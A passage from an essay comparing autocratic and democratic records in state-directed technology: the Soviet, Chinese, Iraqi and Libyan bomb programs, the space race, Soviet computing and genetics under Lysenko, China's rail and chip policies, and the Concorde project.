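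The reports were also awkward to use, because Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and the physicists did the work independently. Espionage spared them dead ends, but they still had to understand the bomb and build the industry to produce it. The device they tested in August 1949 was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

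The Soviet bomb program caused enormous human suffering. Lyons, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, says that half a million or more prisoners mined uranium and did construction work. Kirkus Reviews, also drawing on Holloway, describes a command system that could pour resources into a top-priority project but had an appalling record on health and safety and did great damage to the environment.

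Stalin largely left the bomb project's physicists to do their work. Hymans cites Holloway's conclusion that physicists kept their independence as a community even inside the bureaucracy that ran the project. Stalin could withdraw this freedom, however. According to Lyons, he reportedly said "We can always shoot them later" when he agreed to leave the physicists in peace.

China took nine years, from 1955 to its first test in October 1964. Soviet specialists helped it start the necessary industry, and in 1957 Moscow promised to supply a sample bomb. The Soviets withheld the sample in 1959 and recalled their experts in 1960, during a famine in China caused by Mao Zedong's economic policies. The Chinese then completed the uranium plant and designed the bomb themselves.

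Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the program and protected its scientists from political interference. Mao badly wanted the bomb but kept disrupting the party and state organizations that had to build it, while a faction around President Liu Shaoqi favored regular administration. Hymans also finds that the project made exceptional progress when Liu's faction had more power and ran into trouble when Mao's did.

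### From the fission bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The same countries and two others went on to develop two-stage hydrogen bombs, in which a fission bomb of the kind used in 1945 compresses and ignites a separate stage of fusion fuel. The table shows the time from each country's first fission test to its first two-stage test with a yield above a megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test above a megaton | Years between |
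|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

China was by far the fastest. Britain and China each tested a smaller two-stage device some months before the dates given here, but using those earlier dates would not change the order. China knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but so did France, which took the longest. The advantage of following other countries therefore cannot fully explain China's speed.

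Measuring from the first fission test, however, makes China's hydrogen bomb program look faster than it was. Chinese theorists began studying the hydrogen bomb at the end of 1960, nearly four years before China's first fission test, and the work took about six and a half years. American physicists had discussed the idea during the war, but President Truman ordered a full effort only in January 1950. The Americans then needed 2.8 years, even though they still had to discover the two-stage design. China overlapped its fission and hydrogen bomb projects, while the United States let years pass between them, which explains much of the difference in the time between the two tests.

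These results fit poorly with the idea that autocracies can only copy. The Soviet hydrogen bomb, unlike the first Soviet fission bomb, was largely designed domestically. In China, two groups of theorists worked separately on a hydrogen bomb before the government combined them in 1965, so the program had some of the parallel effort that Sah and Stiglitz associated with a polyarchy.

### Does scientists' autonomy decide the outcome?

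Hymans attributes the slowdown to bad management. A bomb project depends on many scientists and technicians being careful, inventive and willing to cooperate, and managers cannot achieve this with threats. Good managers provide ample resources, let staff control how they work, and win their commitment, most likely by appealing to national pride.

Hymans argues that whether leaders behave this way depends mainly on the kind of state they run. In a legal-rational state, a term he takes from Max Weber, rules and professional officials restrain a leader who wants to meddle. In a neo-patrimonial state, power depends on personal favor, every decision tends to become political, and officials learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves. This distinction is closer to state capacity than to regime type, so Hymans can explain Soviet success by pointing out that Soviet communism, though repressive,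 was bureaucratic.

Iraq is his clearest example of failure. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked Mahdi Obeidi how soon his team could get its first gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. By the Gulf War of 1991, after ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

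Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb*, used archives and interviews to reconstruct the Iraqi and Libyan programs and found a different fault, which was that the two dictators hardly managed the programs for most of the time these existed. Both had weakened the state to protect themselves, Saddam by splitting it into competing agencies and Muammar Gaddafi by dismantling most of its institutions. This left them with no reliable way to plan a complicated project or check its progress.

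In 1985, Iraq's leading nuclear scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Kamel, and Saddam put Kamel in charge of them. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) adds that Saddam knew he was not getting the full story but lacked the institutions to audit his scientists.

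Libya's problems were more basic. Some nuclear staff stayed home because of the commute or because they had taken second jobs. Egyptian employees effectively went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes, and technicians left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady power supply would break it.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions hurt both programs but disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. Hymans argues that mismanagement had already ruined the Iraqi project by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was improving after Kamel's takeover and would most likely have produced a bomb in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If so, a table that lists Iraq as a failure makes autocratic management look worse than it was. But hardly anyone could have stopped Saddam from starting that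 war, so autocratic rule may still be why Iraq never built a bomb.

Differences in priority also complicate the comparison. At a 2017 seminar, Braut-Hegghammer said that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority, unlike Stalin after Hiroshima (VCDNP 2017). In a 2018 comparison of both countries with North Korea, she argued that a state forced to rely on itself may start with inferior technology but is better prepared in the long run than one that buys equipment off the shelf.

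### What the reviewers disputed

Kampani made the sharpest criticisms of Hymans in the roundtable. Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani blamed their own chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on a technique that failed when a proven one was available. Politicians interfered more in Mao's China than in Saddam's Iraq, yet China succeeded. Iraq also built missiles and chemical and biological weapons under Saddam.

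Hymans replied that a bad state makes failure likely but not certain, and that an exceptional manager such as Nie can offset it. He also pointed to the struggle between Mao and Liu to explain why China's project did well at some times and badly at others. This explanation is plausible as history, but it makes the theory hard to test. Unless someone can establish which faction was ahead without looking at how the bomb project was doing, the theory can be made to fit almost any result.

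Fuhrmann objected that Hymans's broad classification of states often doesn't match how they treated their scientists. The United States, which ran the fastest project, scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans used as a rough measure. Ten of the 17 countries score low on it: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia.

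Sorting the projects by that list separates them more sharply than sorting by regime. Four of the ten low scorers succeeded, taking 16.5 years on average. Of the other seven countries, all but South Korea succeeded, taking 6.5 years on average. Unlike the gap between regimes, this gap remains when the projects are split by start date. Among projects begun before 1970, the low scorers averaged 9.5 years and the others 6.8. Among those begun later, South Africa's was by far the fastest, and it was one of only two from outside the low-scoring group.

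There are very few cases, and the index is weak. Hymans himself calls it "really very crude" and considers India's institutions of the 1960s and 1970s strong. Fuhrmann describes the Soviet Union as neo-patrimonial, though it is not on his list of low scorers, and adding it to that list changes the averages to 7 and 14 years. State capacity still seems to be a better guide than elections to how long a bomb project took.

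### Rulers who start what they cannot finish

Autocracies may have so many failed projects partly because some of them start projects that other governments would not. Way and Weeks measured personalist rule with eight questions, such as whether high office depends on the leader's favor and whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Between 1946 and 2009, personalist governments were pursuing the bomb in 5.4% to 7% of their years in power, depending on whose program dates one uses. The rate for all other governments was 2.1% to 2.7%.

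Those percentages could be high only because personalist rulers take so long, so Way and Weeks also looked at just the decision to start a program. In their basic model, a personalist government was about 2.5 times as likely as another government to start one in any given year. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 15 to 17 starts, but personalist governments were more likely to start programs across their models.

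Researchers offer two reasons why a dictator might seek nuclear weapons. A dictator who fears a coup has to keep his army weak, and a bomb can deter foreign enemies without giving his generals more power. Few people can veto the expense, either. North Korea kept paying for its program in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

Nuclear projects can succeed under personalist rulers, as they did under Stalin and Mao, both of whom Way and Weeks count as personalist. They note that such a ruler can still have a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin did. Projects do poorly when the ruler lacks one. Libya's project ran for 33 years and never came close to a bomb, and a cabinet or party committee with the power to overrule Gaddafi would probably have stopped it much sooner.

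## Soviet and American records in space flight, computing and genetics

The Soviet bomb program had almost limitless resources and, until the late 1950s, no internal competition. In *Fighting Each Other*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2014) warns that this made it an exception among large Soviet science projects, although many writers treat it as typical. Soviet results in space flight, computing and genetics varied widely, even though the country remained a one-party state with the same main rival. The Soviet Union beat the United States into orbit but lost the race to land people on the Moon, fell behind in computers and suppressed genetics for seventeen years.

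### First into orbit

The early Soviet lead in space came from a missile, the R-7, which Sergei Korolev's design bureau had built to carry a heavy nuclear warhead to the United States. It was therefore powerful enough to lift a satellite or, with an added stage, a person. American engineers had planned a satellite since 1955, but in their first launch attempt after Sputnik, in December 1957, the rocket rose a few feet and collapsed in flames.

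| Step | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | October 1957 | January 1958 |
| First person in orbit | April 1961 | February 1962 |
| Decision to land on the Moon | August 1964 | May 1961 |
| First crew around the Moon | Never | December 1968 |
| First crew on the Moon | Never | July 1969 |

The Soviet Union launched a satellite less than four months before the United States and put a person in orbit ten months before it. Andrew Erickson (2018), in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*, quotes an explanation from Sergei Khrushchev, a missile engineer and the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev: "we were in a great hurry, while they were not." The United States had bombers stationed within reach of Soviet cities, so it needed a long-range missile less urgently. These successes are good evidence of Soviet speed but weaker evidence of quality. Engineers assembled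 each Sputnik hastily as a one-off, and the R-7 rocket was powerful enough to let them use simple, heavy equipment. A Moon landing needed light electronics, which Soviet industry could not supply.

### Why the Soviet Union never reached the Moon

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. Korolev spent years trying to get a similar commitment. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*, he complained in May 1964 to Leonid Brezhnev, who oversaw the space program, that Khrushchev had not kept a promise to support a landing. Khrushchev approved one that August.

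The Americans landed on the Moon eight years and two months after deciding to do so. At the same pace, the Soviet Union, which started later, would have landed a cosmonaut in the autumn of 1972. Its Moon rocket, the N-1, failed on its fourth launch that November, as it had on the first three, and the government suspended the program in 1974. The late start can therefore account for the Soviet Union losing the race to the Moon but not for its failure to land a cosmonaut at all.

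Money explains part of it. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts American spending on Apollo, the Moon landing program, at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. For the Soviet effort, Erickson reports one estimate of about $12–13.5 billion, from Siddiqi, and another of $49 billion, from a Library of Congress analyst who accounted for the smaller Soviet economy. If both are roughly right, the Soviet Union spent about half as much as the United States but made a larger economic sacrifice. The Soviet program employed about 500,000 people at its peak and Apollo 417,000, so the Soviets weren't short of people.

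The military, which paid for most Soviet rocketry, wanted missiles, and two successive defense ministers opposed going to the Moon. The same design bureaus and factories built both missiles and spacecraft, so the N-1 Moon rocket had to compete with the nuclear buildup for money.

### Soviet rivals and American managers

The N-1 also suffered from a feud over its engines. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, a combination that can lift more weight. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, insisted on toxic propellants that can stay in a rocket's tanks for long periods. The military preferred these because it wanted missiles that were always ready to fire.

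In July 1962 a commission of dozens of scientists, engineers and officers studied the dispute for two weeks and unanimously backed Korolev. Glushko then refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but failed to reconcile them. Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose organization had never flown a rocket engine.

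Glushko could defy the government because the military needed his missile engines. He kept criticizing the N-1 and joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, in proposing a competing Moon rocket. In 1967, when more than 500 organizations were already working on the N-1, the leadership funded their rocket too, then dropped it in 1968.

Siddiqi attributes this waste to the officials who chose between projects. They knew missiles well but could hardly judge plans for space travel. They also feared offending the designers' powerful patrons. The designer Chelomei, for example, had hired Khrushchev's son. The officials therefore often approved several projects for the same purpose. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, his successor, Brezhnev, avoided taking sides between rival missile designers and paid for both.

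Chulkov (2014), in *Innovation in centralized organizations*, proposes to explain Soviet innovation with Sah and Stiglitz's model of hierarchies and polyarchies. In that model, Soviet rocketry looks more like a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, than a hierarchy, even though the economy was planned, because a designer turned down by one patron could try another. Harrison (2004), in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, finds earlier competition of this kind under Stalin, when rival inventors sought state money to develop jet propulsion. But a polyarchy needs enough money for everything it approves, and the Soviet space program didn't have it.

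NASA, the American space agency, let companies compete for contracts and then closely supervised the winners. In 1962 it chose to land on the Moon using a small craft that would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. Korolev chose the same method in 1964, but Chelomei was still proposing a different one in late 1966. NASA tracked 90,000 key events across 800 organizations and kept a representative at each contractor. Some Soviet suppliers didn't know they were supposed to provide parts for the Moon program.

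Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes NASA as a centralized, top-down system and the Soviet program as a socialist version of a competitive market. Erickson nevertheless thinks democracy helped NASA, because its centralized management depended on open negotiation among many organizations, which is harder in a closed state. He relies heavily on interviews with Joseph Gavin, who ran the lunar lander program at the Grumman company, so his explanation is partly the winners' own. Autocracy did not make unity impossible, since Stalin imposed it on the Soviet bomb program after Hiroshima, though the Moon program lacked it. Elections did not stop Apollo, which outlasted two changes of president, although spending had peaked in 1966, well before the presidency changed parties in 1969.

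### Testing and risk in the Moon race

The difference in quality is clearest in ground testing. Over ten years, technicians recorded 14,247 failures or anomalies in tests of the American lunar lander. They explained all but 22, and replaced the parts involved in those. The Soviet program never built a stand to test the whole first stage of its N-1 rocket, whose 30 engines had to fire together. All four N-1s launched between February 1969 and November 1972 failed before the first stage finished burning. The second fell back and destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before the American landing.

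Korolev went ahead without the test stand because he was short of time and money, not because his staff were afraid to give him bad news. Leonid Voskresensky, one of his deputies, argued so fiercely for the stand that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick, and Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

The Soviet Union was not always more reckless than the United States. In 1968, American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon. That December, NASA sent Apollo 8 there on the first crewed flight of its Saturn V rocket. The Soviet Union had planned its own crewed flight for the same month but canceled it because two uncrewed test craft had suffered serious failures on their return to Earth. Both governments must have known the danger was real, because men had died in both programs the year before.

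### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet computing began well. Sergei Lebedev's team had a small electronic computer running near Kiev by the end of 1951. His BESM-6, from the late 1960s, came close to the best Western machines, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017).

Soviet factories made few computers, however, and the different models could not easily share programs or data. The BESM-6 handled text and numbers in groups of six bits and the Minsk-32 in groups of seven. In 1964, the American company IBM had announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that used groups of eight and could run the same software. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum notes that Soviet machines without eight-bit groups would have struggled to exchange information with the IBM computers that dominated the Western market.

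Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified files to trace how the Soviet government came to copy IBM's System/360. By 1967 the leadership had accepted that its efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was growing. Bodrova and Kalinov blame the decision to copy on ministries that put their own interests first and on leaders who did not see how important computers were. They also say the government ignored alternatives from leading scientists.

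The scientists were not uniformly opposed to following IBM. In 1966 Lebedev's own institute wrote favorably about the System/360 in a report for the new project, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The date of the final choice is uncertain. Cappiello's thesis points to a Central Committee resolution of 1967, while the CIA concluded that the decision apparently came in 1969, when five East European allies joined the project.

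Planners hoped to have 35,000 of the new computers, called Ryad, running across the Soviet bloc by 1980. Copying IBM's System/360 gave them access to a large stock of existing software and spared them years of design work, which helped the Soviet Union get a working computer family sooner. But it also limited the computers to the quality of an older American design. When the first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

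This fits the theory that a single funder avoids projects whose prospects it cannot judge. But IBM was also a large hierarchy, and it took an enormous risk on the System/360, which cost about $5 billion. The difference was that other American companies remained free to try something else. Digital Equipment Corporation, for instance, built a business on smaller, cheaper machines, which Soviet planners later copied too.

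### A computer network that the ministries blocked

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet military computing specialist, had an original idea for a computer network. He proposed that the armed forces connect their computers and also use them to help run the civilian economy. An audience of mostly generals disliked the plan, and a commission rejected it, saying that military and civilian tasks must not mix. Kitov says in a recollection on the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's site that he was expelled from the Communist Party and lost his post.

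Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, campaigned from 1963 until his death in 1982 for a still larger system called OGAS. It would have linked Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centers in factories so planners could manage the economy in real time. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* recounts how he took the plan to the Politburo, the party's top committee, on October 1, 1970. The finance minister opposed it, partly because a rival agency would have gained power. The Politburo approved separate computer systems for managing factories and ministries but not the national network to connect them.

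By then the United States had ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for it, and university researchers did much of the work. Its first two computers exchanged a message on October 29, 1969.

In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters argues that state funding and cooperation made ARPANET possible, while unregulated competition among self-interested institutions undermined Soviet network projects. In *The Soviet Internet* (2016), he rejects technical backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks.

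None of the ministries that blocked OGAS could build a national network alone, but each could help to stop one. They were not independent funders, so Peters's account need not contradict Qian and Xu, who trace the troubles of socialist research to its having too few such funders. In rocketry, the state started too many projects because a designer needed only one strong patron, whereas it never really started OGAS because that project needed nearly everyone's consent.

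ARPANET fits the theory less well, because a single government agency paid for it when nobody knew whether such a network would be useful. This was possible partly because ARPA could begin cheaply. It had connected only four sites by the end of 1969, and failure would have cost it little. ARPA was also one source of money among many. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had shown little interest in breaking messages into small packets, the method underlying the network, but it could not stop ARPA from trying it.

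The two networks also had very different purposes. ARPANET let researchers share computers, while OGAS was meant to reorganize a whole economy and would have exposed the false figures that factories and ministries reported to their superiors. Popper's warning about remaking society from a blueprint applies much more to OGAS than to ARPANET. The United States never attempted anything like OGAS, so we can't tell whether an American version would have succeeded.

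### Lysenko and the suppression of genetics

In genetics, the Soviet government decided which scientific theory counted as true. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for chilling moist seeds so that winter wheat could be sown in spring. The technique does affect some plants, but Lysenko claimed that it would greatly raise harvests and that plants could pass the acquired changes on to their offspring. He eventually denied that genes existed.

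Lysenko's promises appealed to a government that had ruined its agriculture by forcing peasants onto collective farms. He offered results within a few years, while plant breeders asked for ten or more. He relied on questionnaires filled in by collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success, rather than on careful field trials. Stalin publicly applauded him in 1935, and Lysenko became head of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's greatest plant geneticist and Lysenko's main opponent, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

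Genetics survived in some institutes until August 1948, when Lysenko told a meeting of the academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the report himself. Biologists who disagreed with Lysenko were now opposing the party. The government closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and ended the teaching of genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or received harsher punishment.

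Lysenko's effect on the food supply is harder to measure. Collectivization and the seizure of grain caused the famine of 1932–33, before he had much power. The delay in adopting hybrid corn was a clearer loss. Breeders produce it by crossing inbred lines, a method Lysenko rejected. Iowa farmers had almost entirely switched to it by the early 1940s, but the Soviet Union began a large program only in the mid-1950s. The damage to science lasted longer. Soviet biology lost a generation of students and teachers and missed the years when researchers elsewhere established that genes consist of DNA and worked out its structure.

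The policy continued after Stalin died in 1953. About 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, but Khrushchev liked him and kept protecting him. Some geneticists found shelter in institutes run by nuclear physicists, who were too valuable for the party to bully. Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics only in 1965, a few months after other party leaders removed Khrushchev from power. Correcting the mistake took 17 years from the ban and about 30 from Stalin's applause, though foreign biologists could have pointed it out at any time. The timing also supports the distinction between personalist and party-based rule, since the correction came after a party elite had replaced its leader.

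The closest American parallel is eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Beginning with Indiana in 1907, more than 30 states passed laws that allowed officials to sterilize people they considered unfit, often because of crude and false ideas about the inheritance of poverty or low intelligence. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. States sterilized more than 60,000 people, and some continued into the 1970s.

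American scientists could attack these ideas openly. The geneticist Hermann Muller did so in 1932 and later won a Nobel Prize. But for decades open criticism did not protect the victims, because most of them were poor or confined to institutions and had little political influence. This suggests that a democracy can be as slow as an authoritarian state to correct a mistake that harms people whom voters ignore.

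American governments also restricted the teaching of biology. From 1925 to 1967, Tennessee banned its public schools from teaching that humans descended from other animals, and that ban lasted longer than the 1948 Soviet ban on genetics. But Tennessee could not stop research in other states. The United States had no close equivalent of the Soviet ban because no American government had the power to close a whole science nationwide by endorsing one man's speech.

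### The limits of a single pair of countries

Comparing the Soviet Union and the United States across several fields shows how the gap between them varied with the task, but not how much of it was due to regime type. The United States was far richer and had come through World War II with its cities and factories intact. Erickson argues that Soviet electronics lagged partly because they had no strong civilian market. A poor democracy with a small consumer economy might have had the same difficulty.

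The Soviet regime also changed somewhat over time. Geneticists lost their scientific freedom under Stalin's personal rule, whereas the Moon program and OGAS failed mostly under Brezhnev, who governed with a committee and tended to avoid hard choices. Too much power at the top may explain the failure in genetics, but it can hardly explain the other two.

The comparison also depends on the choice of fields, and these three are famous partly because their outcomes were so dramatic. Soviet mathematicians and theoretical physicists were then among the best in the world, and their work needed little equipment and few official approvals. Including their fields would make the Soviet record look better, while including consumer electronics or pharmaceuticals would make it look worse.

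## Industrial technology programs in China and in democracies

The government that orders a bomb or a Moon rocket is its only customer. When a state tries to lead a civilian industry, the industry's products must also find other buyers, so outsiders can judge the results by prices, market shares and exports. China has tried this since the 1980s, in fields from railways to computer chips. Britain, France, Japan and the United States have also tried it, and their results were as uneven as China's.

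### From the 863 Program to high-speed rail

China's 863 Program takes its name from March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, to warn that the country was falling behind in high technology. Deng approved their plan within days, and for the next thirty years the program funded research in fields such as biotechnology, lasers and automation. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, write that it began in a period when Beijing abandoned a series of unrealistic five-year plans halfway through. The program aimed mainly to keep Chinese researchers from falling far behind those abroad, so it had few sales targets that could be used to judge it.

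Expert panels helped decide who got state research money, but a determined cheat could fool them. In 2003 Chen Jin, a professor in Shanghai, unveiled what he said was an advanced signal-processing chip of his own design, and he then collected about 100 million yuan in public funds. In January 2006 an anonymous accuser revealed online that the chip he had unveiled was a Motorola chip with the maker's name sanded off. Chen's university dismissed him that May. Officials had missed the fraud for three years, but the Chinese internet was still open enough for someone to expose it.

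High-speed rail had a much clearer goal, because fast trains already ran in Japan and Europe. China required foreign train makers to form joint ventures with Chinese companies and hand over key technology in return for a share of the work. The network grew from 417 miles in 2008 to 27,984 in 2023, according to *Made in China 2025*, a staff study for the U.S.-China Commission (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025). CRRC, the state-owned train maker, now competes with the foreign companies that provided the technology.

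China's high-speed rail lines were also cheap to build. Construction Management's *Why China can build high speed rail so cheaply* reports World Bank figures of $17–21 million per kilometer in China, $25–39 million in Europe and about $56 million in California. California's voters approved a high-speed line in 2008 that was supposed to open by 2020, and it still carries no passengers. But Japan, also a democracy, opened the world's first high-speed line in 1964 after about five years of construction, and France opened its first in 1981. California's delays therefore have more to do with American building practices than with democracy.

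It is harder to say whether China built too much. The World Bank (2019) estimated that the network as of 2015 earned an economic return of 8%, counting benefits such as shorter journeys and less crowded roads. The study behind that estimate, *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), found that high-speed lines justify their cost only where very many people use them. China built its busiest routes first and has more than doubled the network since 2015, so the newer lines probably earn less. The national railway company owed more than 6 trillion yuan by 2023. In a large corruption case in 2013, a court gave Liu Zhijun, the railway minister during the boom, a suspended death sentence for taking bribes.

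### Targets and results under Made in China 2025

In 2015 China announced Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to become a leader in ten manufacturing sectors. An advisory body of academics and industry experts added more than 250 specific targets. The table lists some of these targets and the results that Blaugher and colleagues found.

| Field | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and hybrid cars | Sell 3 million Chinese-made vehicles a year | 3.5 million in 2021 |
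| New drugs | 5–10 approved abroad by 2025 | 7 approved in the United States since 2019 |
| Industrial robots | 70% of the Chinese market by 2025 | 52% in 2024 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% of the Chinese market by 2025 | About 33% |
| Trains | 40% of sales abroad by 2025 | 16% |
| Passenger jets | Deliver a 150-seat jet by 2020 | First delivery in 2023 |
| Chips | 50% of Chinese demand by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |

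By their count, China met most of its main targets in five of the ten sectors. The South China Morning Post, however, counted 86% of China's targets as met, while the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged that China had become a technological leader in only three sectors.

Scores of this kind partly measure how ambitious the planners were. The chip targets rested on very optimistic forecasts, so the industry could miss them by a wide margin and still grow rapidly. In wind power, Chinese companies already held over 95% of their home market when the plan began, so their success there is little evidence that the plan worked. The train makers missed their export target partly because they were so busy at home.

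*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimated that China's subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favored sectors cost about 4% of its national income a year. Blaugher and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 1.7% for 2019, which still exceeded China's defense budget.

Local governments wasted much of the money by backing the same industries as their neighbors. A 2025 study by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, summarized in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, found that companies in cities that copied other cities' policies had lower revenue, profits and productivity. Boullenois and colleagues note that growth in China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labor and capital, stalled during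 the same decade. They wrote their study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, but they also credit the plan with a remarkable rise in industrial ability.

China's electric car industry produced both successful companies and waste. Beijing subsidized makers and buyers, and from 2015 to 2019 it limited the subsidies to cars with Chinese batteries. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis and took stakes in suppliers. BYD, the most successful carmaker, sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2024. Chinese brands' share of the European Union's electric car market rose from under 1% to 8% in four years. Yet most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries lose money, and in past downturns government support kept weak ones in business. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this was a polyarchy, because a carmaker needed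 the support of only one city. As in their model, many bad projects went ahead along with the good ones.

### The national chip funds

China's largest effort to steer a single industry with state investment began in 2014 with the National Integrated Circuit Fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024, or about $95 billion in total, according to China Policy's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. Blaugher and colleagues estimate that total state-led investment, including provincial money and other state support, was more than $150 billion by 2024.

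Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Most of the growth was in older types of chips, which cars and household appliances still need in huge numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, judges that Chinese factories can now make these chips at full capacity and at a profit, largely by selling to Chinese customers. They remain behind in the most advanced chips and in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon.

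Even there, dependence on foreign suppliers is shrinking. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese companies made about 35% of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% the year before. The Chinese memory chip maker CXMT had seven times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A worldwide shortage had pushed up memory prices, so CXMT's output grew less than its revenue.

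The funds are hard to judge because the United States has, since October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions held back the most advanced Chinese factories, but they also gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to choose domestic suppliers, which no subsidy had done on the same scale.

Some of the money was lost to fraud and hopeless projects. The Young Reporter's *No experience, no technology, no talent* describes a government-backed chip factory in Wuhan, planned at 128 billion yuan, that became an abandoned building site overgrown with weeds. In 2022 investigators began arresting people connected with the Big Fund, including two of its former top managers. Caixin Global's *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption* (2025) reports that the crackdown also led to the conviction of Zhao Weiguo, former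 chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, once among China's most ambitious chip companies. Cui's *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (2025) reports that a court found him guilty of crimes including helping an associate's company buy property at a low price.

The Big Fund has since become more selective. In early 2026 it began selling shares in several chip companies, including Anlogic, which had falling revenue and lost more than 230 million yuan in 2025. This suggests that a state investor can withdraw from a weak company, although selling a few percent of a listed company is much easier than closing a half-built factory. The fund still backs the industry's leader, SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, and became its third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

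### Three attempts at a supersonic airliner

Democracies have wasted money on industrial technology too, and Concorde is a famous example. Britain and France signed a treaty in November 1962 to build an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Officials first expected development to cost about £150–170 million. It eventually cost more than £1 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the increase.

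The British government elected in 1964 wanted to cancel Concorde, but the treaty with France had no clause that allowed one country to leave. Britain stayed in after government lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. Both governments had wanted a partner that could not easily back out, so neither could stop when the costs rose. Engineers solved the technical problems, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. But it burned a lot of fuel, and many countries would not allow sonic booms over land. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines.

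The Soviet Union built a similar aircraft, the Tu-144, which flew two months before Concorde. It carried passengers on only 55 flights before the airline withdrew it in 1978. The United States began its own project in 1963 and chose Boeing to build the plane, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, before a prototype had flown.

The three projects had almost the same goal in the same decade, and the Soviet Union flew first. The United States lost the least because its legislature could stop the spending. Britain also had elections and a free press, but it had signed an agreement that did not leave it free to stop.

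### Two Japanese projects and the CHIPS Act

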